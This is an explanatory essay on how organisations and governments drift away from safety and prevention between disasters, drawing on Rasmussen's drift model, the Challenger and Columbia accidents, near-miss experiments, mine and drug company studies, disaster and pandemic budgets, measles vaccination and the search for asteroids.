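Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured an organisation's work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers try to avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to push work towards the accident boundary. People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules, and under steady pressure this variation becomes a drift towards accidents.

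People notice rising costs and tiredness long before either becomes a crisis, but they may get no such warning about safety. Hazardous plants usually have several defences against the same accident, so nothing visible happens when one lapses. Suppose a plant gets into a dangerous situation 50 times a year and has four independent defences, each of which fails one time in ten. An accident happens only if all four fail, so the chance of an accident is about 0.5 per cent a year. If the staff stop using one defence, the chance rises to about 5 per cent a year, but the plant still has a 78 per cent chance of going the next five years without an accident. For this reason, Rasmussen expected layered defences to decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

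Whether a shortcut is safe also depends on what other people are doing. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, the berth, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments and organisations made these decisions, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined.

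Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people adapt to them, as drivers do to better brakes and builders do to levees. Safety campaigns can counter the drift, but only while they continue. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it, which he thought could be safer than a large margin that wears away unnoticed.

His evidence has the same weakness as the South Florida case. It came largely from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and nobody investigates an organisation that drifts but stops before an accident. The model also doesn't specify how fast organisations drift, so it cannot show how close a particular one is to an accident.

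### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The joints were designed so that the gas would never damage the rings. When it did, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and let the shuttle keep flying. NASA waived its own requirements for the O-rings, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

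The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to accept repeated departures from its safety standard because nothing has gone wrong. Her *System Effects* explains why each decision made sense to the people who made it. Damage on one flight was often followed by little or none on the next, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, it seemed to show that the joint was working as predicted. Unusually bad damage seemed unlikely to recur. In January 1985, for example, a shuttle flew after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, and hot gas got past the first ring to the second. Engineers wanted data on how cold affected the rings, but such cold was rare in Florida and the work had low priority.

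A year later, the forecast for Challenger's launch was colder than anything in the engineers' experience. The evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed it by telephone. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay and proposed a minimum launch temperature of 53°F (12°C). NASA's booster manager replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Launches normally required evidence that flying was safe, but now the engineers had to prove it was unsafe, and they lacked the data. Thiokol's managers voted without the engineers to reverse the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

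Vaughan rejects the simpler explanation that managers knew the danger and gambled, because NASA had not hidden the O-ring problem. Its review boards knew about the damage but relied on the project engineers' own analysis that it was tolerable. Normalisation was incomplete, though, as some engineers were alarmed and said so. They lost the argument partly because managers had more power.

The shuttle's record of success also seemed more reassuring than it was. Challenger was lost on the 25th launch, after 24 successes. Even if each launch had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in disaster, there would have been a 29 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row.

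### What had come back 17 years later

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA had normalised foam damage much as it had normalised O-ring damage. The design requirements prohibited foam from hitting the shuttle, but foam may have come off on every flight. It had fallen from the same part of the tank on about 10 per cent of the flights with usable evidence.

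In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the shuttle's fuel tank hit one of the boosters. Managers classified the problem as less serious than earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank, and postponed the deadline for fixing it until after Columbia's flight. When engineers asked for images of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers cancelled one request and told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for another, which they could hardly do without the images.

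After the Challenger accident, NASA reviewed every critical component, began recording trends in faults, brought astronauts into management and set up a safety office at headquarters. But the office never got the direct authority that the Challenger inquiry had recommended, and programmes still funded the local safety staff who oversaw them. Funding rose after the accident and then fell. The number of safety staff also rose, then fell as NASA handed more of the work to contractors. The board found that one person held at least three safety posts.

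This looks like attention decay, but Vaughan says nobody can know how much of it came from forgetting. The White House and Congress set NASA's budget, and NASA had new deadlines to meet for the International Space Station. A manager who remembered Challenger perfectly would still have had to find savings. The reforms may also have reassured people. Many at NASA thought the agency had changed so much since 1986 that the two accidents could have nothing in common.

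After the loss of Challenger, the space shuttle flew 87 missions without a major accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, had found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. A run of 87 safe flights had a 42 per cent chance if the engineers were right, and was almost certain if the managers were. The run therefore favoured the managers' figure by only about 2.4 to 1, and the loss of Challenger had already counted heavily against that figure.

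NASA still cared about safety in general and grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faults such as damaged wiring, but it neglected a problem it had classified as routine. Hindsight makes that mistake look more obvious than it was, because shuttles flew with many known anomalies and investigators concentrated on the two that killed people. To learn how well normalisation predicts accidents, researchers would also have to count the tolerated faults that never did any harm.

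### How people judge a lucky escape

Experiments can separate luck from judgement more cleanly than an inquiry. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Each participant read the same decisions with one of three endings. In one, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost.

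Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no trouble, and rated both differently from the one who lost the spacecraft. Only the position of the sun separated the near miss from the failure. Outcomes can be useful evidence about a manager when little else is known, but these participants knew what the manager had done. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a similar experiment in which 142 pilots judged flights into doubtful weather that ended safely, in a close call or in a crash.

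Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect what people do next. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe storm was almost certain. Driving through it carried a 40 per cent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. About three-quarters of those told that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of those told nothing about earlier storms.

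Some of that confidence could be reasonable, because a rover that keeps surviving storms may be tougher than its designers thought. But people who reasoned this way should have lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer without necessarily changing that estimate. This suggests that repeating the odds may not help much, because people may already accept them.

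A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* describes a near miss as "resilient" when people think good preparation prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" when they think luck did. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, highlights a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern appeared in scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

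In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found something similar when they told people about earlier hurricanes. People who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard nothing, unless the account included obvious bad signs. Accounts without such signs also made people more optimistic in general, which partly explained their choices.

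*A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* found in a survey of 298 people that they differ in how they tend to see near misses, so two managers may well disagree about the same incident. Most of the AI incidents that companies had disclosed by late 2026 can be seen as either warnings or reassurance, since they showed that safeguards could fail but did little harm.

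These experiments used short, mostly imaginary scenarios, and the participants risked nothing themselves. They show that a lucky escape can make people bolder, but not how long the effect lasts or whether a real safety department would correct it.

### How long do organisations remember an accident?

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) measured learning in American coal mines by changes in their accident rates. According to BYU, Madsen's university, the data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents between 1983 and 2006.

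| Earlier event | Fall in the chance of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% | Two years, then faded to nothing by about year five |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% | One year |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | 2.5–3% | Still present after two years, stronger in years three and four, then faded |

If the first effect faded evenly after the second year, half of it was gone about three and a half years after the accident. This is close to the rough four-year estimate for flood insurance, although that estimate describes purchases rather than accidents.

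Mines learned much less from a minor accident than from a fatal one. Minor accidents are more common, so their effects might add up, but each effect lasted only a year. Madsen recommended that mines learn more from minor accidents, and that investigators spend more effort on finding out what happened and less on punishing people.

The 85 per cent figure may rest on very few events. Madsen estimated that a typical mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years. If all the mines in the study had been typical, only seven or eight of the 938 fatal incidents would normally have been followed by another at the same mine within two years. Large or dangerous mines would have had more repeat accidents, but probably too few for a precise estimate. Mines may also have become safer because they produced less after an accident or because inspectors came more often. Madsen could not determine which mechanism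 was responsible.

The small effect on other mines could prevent more fatal incidents in total. There were about 39 a year nationwide, so a 2.5 per cent fall would prevent about one a year, while an 85 per cent fall at one typical mine for two years would prevent less than a hundredth of an incident. The national effect later grew stronger, which BYU attributes to tighter regulation, and regulation doesn't depend on what individual miners remember.

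Madsen suggested that mines lose the lessons of an accident because staff leave. Annual turnover was 37 per cent. If departures were random, only 40 per cent of those present at an accident would still be there after two years, and 10 per cent after five. But turnover can't easily explain why the effect began to fade only after two years, when most of the witnesses would already have left. New procedures or closer inspection may have preserved the lessons for a while.

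Accident rates show whether an organisation became safer, but not what it did differently. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) examined what drug companies did after serious errors. It covered 146 companies between 1997 and 2004, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*. After a serious error with a drug, companies ran more extensive clinical trials, published more about the results, and paid less attention to other goals, such as innovation and efficiency. As time passed without another serious error, they returned to those goals and focused less on safety.

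This helps explain why companies return to their old habits. A safety drive takes money and staff from other work, so the managers who lose them have a reason to want them back, and each quiet year strengthens their case. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* also lists staff turnover, reorganisation and changes of leadership among the causes. One of the researchers, Francisco Polidoro, said in a press release that a period without serious errors does not justify a weaker focus on safety. That is too strong as a general rule, since a company may have solved the problem that caused the error, and a long run of good results is some evidence that it has.

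UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) presents the cycle as common to all industries, but the study covered only drug companies. The data also span only eight years, which is short for establishing a cycle because many companies would have had time for only one rise and fall.

### Learning from accidents that almost happened

If organisations learn mainly from serious accidents and forget within five years, a safe organisation will usually have little to learn from. In their 1991 paper *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that organisations could learn more from each event by examining it in greater detail and collecting interpretations from people with different concerns. Organisations could also study what they called near-histories, events that almost happened, and hypothetical histories, such as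 simulations and imagined scenarios.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose an airport has a collision once every 100 years on average, and one dangerous encounter in 50 ends in a collision. The airport has about five such encounters a decade. If conditions become three times as dangerous, the number rises to about 15. A careful manager could notice that increase, even though there would still be a 74 per cent chance of no collision in that decade.

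March and colleagues noted that a near miss is ambiguous. When a pilot avoids a collision, the event shows both that collisions can happen and that pilots can avoid them. An organisation may also have to choose between an interpretation that everybody accepts and one that is correct. NASA's staff largely agreed about the foam that struck the space shuttle, which helped them coordinate their work but also kept them from correcting their shared mistake.

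Organisations can learn from near misses only if people report them, which is why aviation has built special reporting systems. Madsen's later research at NASA found that people recorded and used near misses better when leaders emphasised both safety and the project's importance, according to Design World. Columbia flew during a period of low reporting. So a fall in reported near misses can mean that an organisation has become safer or that it has stopped looking for them.

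### Do some organisations stay wary through success?

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. These included air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and parts of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. The researchers called them *high-reliability organisations*. A World Bank workshop in 1989 described them as able to work close to the boundary of safety while remaining efficient and safe. Rasmussen later hoped other organisations could learn to do roughly the same.

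Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe argued in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) that these organisations keep looking for signs of failure even when things go well. Their staff distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations and prepare to recover from surprises. In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. In one story they tell, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the seaman was commended at a ceremony the next day. At NASA, by contrast, when engineers went outside the proper channels to ask for images of the shuttle Columbia, their managers apologised to the Defense Department.

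The main objection is that researchers chose these organisations because they had succeeded. If 100 identical organisations each had a 3 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, about 54 would have had none after 20 years. A researcher who visited only those 54 would find shared habits, but the other 46 might have had the same habits. Studies of successful organisations need a comparison with similar ones that failed, and the early research had none.

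Luck is a weaker explanation for some of the cases than for others. Aircraft carriers handle thousands of landings a year and air traffic controllers handle far more flights, so carelessness would probably show up in their records fairly soon. Their staff also see small failures all the time, which gives them something to stay wary about. An organisation guarding against an event that might happen once in a century gets much less feedback, and it is unclear whether it could keep up the same habits. Reliability in one part of an organisation also doesn't guarantee reliability elsewhere in it. In 2010 one of Pacific Gas and Electric's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people.

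In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on what looked like one of its best examples, the US military's control of nuclear weapons, which had never produced an accidental nuclear detonation. He found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the alarm that ordered interceptors to take off, and pilots started down the runway in planes armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving towards the planes and flashing his lights.

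## Why do governments cut prevention between crises?

NASA's safety budget depended partly on Congress and the White House, where officials have to win elections. If voters don't reward prevention, neglecting it may cost a politician nothing. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by comparing federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,100 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In simplified form, their equation for a county in a given election is

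president's party's vote share = county effect + year effect + *b*₁ damage + *b*₂ relief + *b*₃ preparedness + *b*₄ previous vote share + error

Relief is money paid after a disaster, such as compensation for ruined crops, and preparedness is money spent beforehand, such as on flood defences. Both are measured per person on a logarithmic scale. The county and year effects serve the same purpose as the similar terms in Gallagher's flood insurance equation.

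Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, and it was precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief. Government spending also favored relief, which averaged $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

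The difference may depend more on who receives the money than on when it is spent. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared benefits, and the 0.4 per cent that went to individuals was too little to show whether voters would reward direct payments for preparedness.

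### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra's best-known figure is that a dollar of preparedness spending saves about $15 in later damage. To get it, they first estimated how damage in a county varied with preparedness spending over the previous two presidential terms. Spending 1 per cent more was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so a reduction of that size would save about $49.4 million, while 1 per cent of preparedness spending over two terms was $6.7 million. That is a saving of $7.37 per dollar within a single term.

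They then added up the savings in all later terms, assuming that flood walls and other projects lose 6 per cent of their value a year and that future savings count for 4 per cent less each year. That roughly doubles the figure, to $15.

The estimate is rough, since the margin of error in the first step alone allows anything from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably save less if governments had already done the most urgent ones. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences, which modelled types of project rather than comparing counties, put the saving from federal mitigation grants at about $6 per dollar. The estimates differ a good deal, but all suggest that the United States was spending too little on prevention.

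### Do voters want prevention?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. Of the 2,932 American adults they surveyed in 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief.

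People may be giving the answer that sounds responsible, so the researchers also looked at real votes. Voters approved 82 per cent of the 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums that legislatures had put on those ballots. With only 11 cases, the difference is less than one referendum. Some of the votes also followed a disaster. California's $4.1 billion flood bond passed in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, though experts had already been warning about the state's levees.

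Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. Survey respondents learned whether each governor had raised spending on prevention or relief. Real voters see relief on the news and seldom hear about a drainage project, so they may favour prevention without knowing which politicians funded it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that attributed opposition to poor information rather than to a lack of experience with disasters. Politicians may also misread the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief, and attributed low spending to legislators who fail to use that support. Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the 2024 study, said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention,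 No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if a project is bipartisan and not wasteful, and officials explain why it is needed. Many projects won't meet all of those conditions.

Support for prevention may still fade. When Gilens and colleagues repeated part of their survey in 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points and support for relief by 3, though prevention remained the more popular priority. Healy and Malhotra cite a much steeper fall in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters ranked hurricane protection first. But the two polls asked different questions, and engineers had repaired many of the levees in between.

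### Pandemic money before and after COVID-19

Public health experts have long complained of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which money arrives during an epidemic and disappears afterwards. Even COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans, may not have produced lasting investment in prevention. Trust for America's Health (2024), a research and advocacy group, warned that the country was returning to "a boom-and-bust cycle".

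The boom consists mostly of emergency money. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) lists what Congress gave the CDC, the main federal public health agency, on top of its regular budget. The agency received about $2 billion for the 2009 flu pandemic, $1.8 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $394 million for Zika in 2016. For COVID-19, it had received $25.2 billion by April 2024, and it administered more than $40 billion in further grants.

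The regular budget changed much less, staying mostly between $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, through three emergencies and the start of a fourth. Congress then raised it by 9 per cent in 2022 and 11.2 per cent in 2023. The table compares this with other measures, in dollars not adjusted for inflation. American figures are for financial years, which end in September.

| Measure | Earlier level | Peak | Latest |
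|---|---|---|---|
| CDC regular budget | About $7.6 billion (2021) | $9.3 billion (2023) | $9.2 billion (2026) |
| Regular yearly payment into CDC's outbreak reserve | $50 million (2019) | $85 million (2020) | $25 million (2026) |
| Staff of the White House pandemic office | No such office (2019) | 15 (2024) | 2 (2026) |
| World Health Organization (WHO) base budget, two years | $3.8 billion (2020–21) | $5.0 billion (2022–23 and 2024–25) | $4.2 billion (2026–27) |

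The CDC kept nearly all of its budget increase in nominal terms. But prices rose by more than 20 per cent between 2021 and 2026, about as much as the budget did, so inflation has erased the whole gain without anyone having to vote for a cut.

Inflation also reduced the value of an older programme. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress began giving states large grants to prepare for health emergencies. Lake County News reports that these fell from $940 million in 2002 to $667 million in 2017, a cut of 29 per cent, or nearly half after inflation. The programme had started from very little, so the half-life of the surge was about 16 years, roughly four times as long as for flood insurance. The grants have since risen to $735 million (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026, *Ready or Not*), but they still buy less than half of what they did in 2002.

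Much of the money for COVID-19 also had an end date, so cuts can come years after the decision that caused them. In 2022 the CDC launched a $5 billion programme to help 107 health departments hire staff and modernise their data systems, and paid for it largely with one-off pandemic funds. The programme ends in November 2027, and the Congressional Research Service warns that there may be no money for those staff afterwards.

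### Forgetting, saving or politics?

A budget can fall because officials lose interest, need the money elsewhere, or oppose what it pays for. The state grants declined slowly under presidents of both parties, which looks most like lost interest. The aim was to save money in 2023, when a deal to raise the federal debt limit took back an estimated $1.5 billion from the CDC.

The cuts since 2025 look different because the CDC has lost staff while its budget has barely changed. By May 2026 it had about 3,600 fewer staff than in September 2024, a fall of 28 per cent, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The Trump administration had proposed cutting the agency's budget by about half for 2026, but a Congress controlled by the president's own party rejected most of that. Congress also wrote detailed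 spending amounts into law and required the health department to keep enough staff to carry out its duties. Even so, by mid-May the department had ended 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent.

Some of these decisions look partisan. In February 2026 the CDC cancelled infrastructure grants in Minnesota, Colorado, Illinois and California, according to the Minnesota Public Health Association's *Standing Up for Public Health Funding* (2026). All four states had Democratic governors.

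Fading public attention still played a part, if only as a justification. When the health department announced in March 2025 that it would take back about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era funds, it said it would stop spending on "a non-existent pandemic that Americans moved on from years ago". Much of the money paid for laboratories and disease surveillance, which are useful in any outbreak. Courts blocked the cut in the states that sued. A new administration with its own reasons for cutting could defend the cut more easily because the public was tired of the pandemic.

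A disaster can also turn people against the institutions that handled it. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws limiting public health powers by September 2021, when COVID-19 was still killing thousands of Americans a week. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in October 2023. Many of the people who turned against these institutions remembered school closures and vaccine mandates and wanted to prevent more of them, so reminding them of the disaster might strengthen their opposition.

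A law can keep a prevention office in existence without keeping it staffed, as happened with the White House pandemic office. After the Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration set up a global health security team in the National Security Council, and the first Trump administration merged it into other teams in 2018. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent pandemic office by statute, so that no president could do this again. But departures in the summer of 2025 left the White House without a senior official for pandemic preparedness or biodefence, according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. The office had two employees in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026).

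### The pandemic agreement

Budgets at international bodies have risen and fallen in similar ways. The WHO roughly halved its budget for outbreaks and crises between 2012–13 and 2014–15, and the largest Ebola epidemic in history began in those years. It raised its base budget by about a third after COVID-19, then cut more than half of that increase for 2026–27, mainly because the United States, its largest donor, decided to leave. That decision also came more from anger over the pandemic than from forgetting it. The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, opened in November 2022 with about $1.4 billion in pledges. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion every year.

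Governments began negotiating a pandemic agreement in 2022, missed their May 2024 deadline and adopted a text in May 2025. Countries that quickly provide samples of a dangerous new germ want a guaranteed share of the vaccines that companies develop from them. The terms of this exchange were the hardest part of the agreement, and governments left them to an annex due by May 2026. The agreement could not open for signature until the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, had adopted the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. It also sets no fixed financial contributions.

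Postponing the annex let governments adopt the rest while they still cared. But it also left the most expensive promises until later, when the pandemic was further in the past and vaccine-producing countries had less reason to make concessions.

### When a vaccine hides the disease

Vaccination can undermine its own support, because it removes the evidence that people need it. Before the measles vaccine arrived in 1963, nearly every American child caught the disease. Health officials declared measles eliminated in the United States in 2000, meaning that no chain of infection had lasted a year, and most parents today have never seen a case. One person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so roughly 93 per cent of people (1 − 1/15) must be immune to stop it spreading. As long as everyone else vaccinates, a child whose parents don't will usually avoid measles anyway.

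Parents seem to respond to how common a disease is. In 1996, the economist Tomas Philipson found that American children got their measles vaccine sooner in places with more measles. In 2018, the economist Emily Oster found that after a county had an outbreak of whooping cough, fewer children started school there unvaccinated. These results suggest that vaccination falls when a disease is rare, although neither study followed a long quiet period.

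Rarity doesn't explain the timing of the recent decline, however. For about two decades after elimination, measles vaccination coverage among American children starting school stayed near 95 per cent, probably because states required the vaccine for school. Coverage then fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25, so the share of children without full protection rose by more than half, from 4.8 to 7.5 per cent.

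Children missed appointments during the pandemic, and disputes over COVID-19 vaccines spread distrust to older vaccines. Formal exemptions from school vaccine rules also rose after 2020, from 2.5 to 3.6 per cent, which could account for less than half of the fall in coverage. Trust for America's Health's *United States Measles Elimination Status* reports that the federal government now recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children, down from 18 in 2024. But most of that reduction came in January 2026, too late to have affected the 2025 outbreaks.

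McKillop and colleagues report that the United States had 2,285 confirmed measles cases in 2025, more than eight times as many as in 2024 and the most since 1991. The country has since lost its elimination status, according to Trust for America's Health's *Statement on the United States Losing Its Measles Elimination Status*. Because measles had been rare, many parents were probably only weakly committed to the vaccine, and school rules compensated for this until distrust and disruption strained them.

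### Prevention money that survived

The best counterexample in American health policy is Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks. It was created in response to the same shock as the shrinking state grants. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for it over ten years, or about $560 million a year. The programme received $850 million in 2026, around 13 per cent less than its original yearly amount after inflation. The country has had no mass-casualty biological attack in that time.

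BioShield had advantages that the grants lacked. Congress committed BioShield's first ten years of funding in advance but reviewed the grants every year. BioShield also guaranteed drug companies a market, which gave them a reason to lobby for it, and it counted as national defence. Comparing two programmes can't show which of these mattered most. Visibility may help too. Healy and Malhotra point to airport security as prevention that voters notice and governments have funded generously.

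Steady funding doesn't guarantee lasting protection, though. The national stockpile that holds BioShield's purchases also keeps ordinary medical supplies. It handed out about 85 million high-grade face masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

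## Have institutions ever prepared for a disaster that had not happened?

Project BioShield has lasted through a long quiet period, but the anthrax letters had already killed five Americans when Congress created it. It is harder to get institutions to pay for protection against something nobody alive has seen happen. Wiener calls this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Communities can learn to manage a fishery because they see the catch shrinking and can try new rules, but they get no such practice with extremely rare catastrophes.

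### Three reasons for neglect

Wiener's first reason is that nothing brings an unprecedented catastrophe to mind. Rarity alone doesn't cause neglect, though. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1978 study in which people greatly overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death, such as tornadoes and botulism, which occasionally kill people and make the news. Wiener's point should therefore apply most strongly to dangers with no examples, and one vivid substitute for an example might do much to overcome that neglect.

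His second reason is that very large numbers numb people's concern. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, people were less willing to send aid that would save 4,500 refugees when the refugees lived in a larger camp. If concern grew only with the square root of the number of deaths, a hazard that kills 100 people every year would get a weight of 10. A hazard with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing 100 million people would cause the same number of deaths on average, but its weight would be 10,000 divided by a million, or 0.01. The square root is only an illustration, but any numbing of this kind gives rare catastrophes less weight than frequent, smaller hazards that kill as many people on average.

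The third reason is that the threat of punishment deters little if a disaster would leave nobody to punish or no court to punish them. Even a smaller disaster can exceed what a company can pay. If a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but its own expected loss is at most $10 million a year. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (Wiener and Hamilton, 2025) applies all three reasons to dangers from space. Asteroids are a good test of the first two reasons but not the third, because nobody causes asteroid strikes.

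### How the search for asteroids began

When Gerrard and Barber wrote *Asteroids and Comets* (1997), they knew of no confirmed death from an asteroid or comet impact in recorded history. In 1908, the largest impact of modern times flattened about 80 million trees around Tunguska, Siberia. Few people lived nearby, and the impact did not lead any government to start looking for asteroids. The first major search began only in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022).

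In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. In March 1989 an asteroid about 300 metres across came within twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only after it had passed. Congress asked NASA to study the problem, and in 1992 the agency proposed a network of six new telescopes, which was never built. It would have cost about $50 million, plus $10 million to $15 million a year to run, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*.

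In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars as wide as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collision a year earlier and watched it through telescopes all over the world. Heidi Hammel, who led observations with the Hubble Space Telescope, called it "a sort of punch in the gut", according to NASA. While the fragments were still falling, a House committee voted to make NASA plan a search for large asteroids. In 1998 Congress gave the agency ten years to find 90 per cent of those at least a kilometre wide, which could cause a global catastrophe.

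Congress asked for its first study before anyone had discovered the comet, so the comet did not put asteroids on the agenda. The timing of the committee's vote suggests that the comet turned a study into a commitment. Films may also have helped. *Shoemaker-Levy 9*, an article on Space.com, notes that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out shortly before Congress authorised a wider search, although that sequence alone doesn't show that they influenced anyone. The association with films could also be a handicap. South Plains Astronomy's *Near-Earth Objects, History and Detection* (2021) reproduces a statement from a congressional hearing conceding that newcomers might think the subject better suited to Hollywood.

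The comet's collision with Jupiter was an unusually good substitute for a disaster. Unlike most near misses, it offered little reassurance, because Jupiter had no defences that anyone could credit with preventing harm. It also showed the whole process, from the comet's approach to the damage, without hurting anybody.

### One target met and one missed

The comet seems to have done more to get a target set than to get the search funded. NASA reached the 1998 target at the end of 2010, about two years late. It never got the money for a new network, so astronomers refurbished older, little-used telescopes. In 2009 the agency was still spending only about $4 million a year on the search, less than half what the 1992 plan would have cost to run.

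In 2005, with the first search unfinished, Congress set a much harder target for 2020, to find 90 per cent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region. By early 2026 surveys had found about 40 per cent of an estimated 25,000, according to Particle News' *NASA warns 15,000 medium near-Earth asteroids remain untracked*. The same article gives a count of 11,493, which would be 46 per cent, so the estimates are loose, but both are far below the target. Even if astronomers had made all of those discoveries since 1998, they would have averaged only about 410 a year, and at that rate reaching 90 per cent would take another 27 years.

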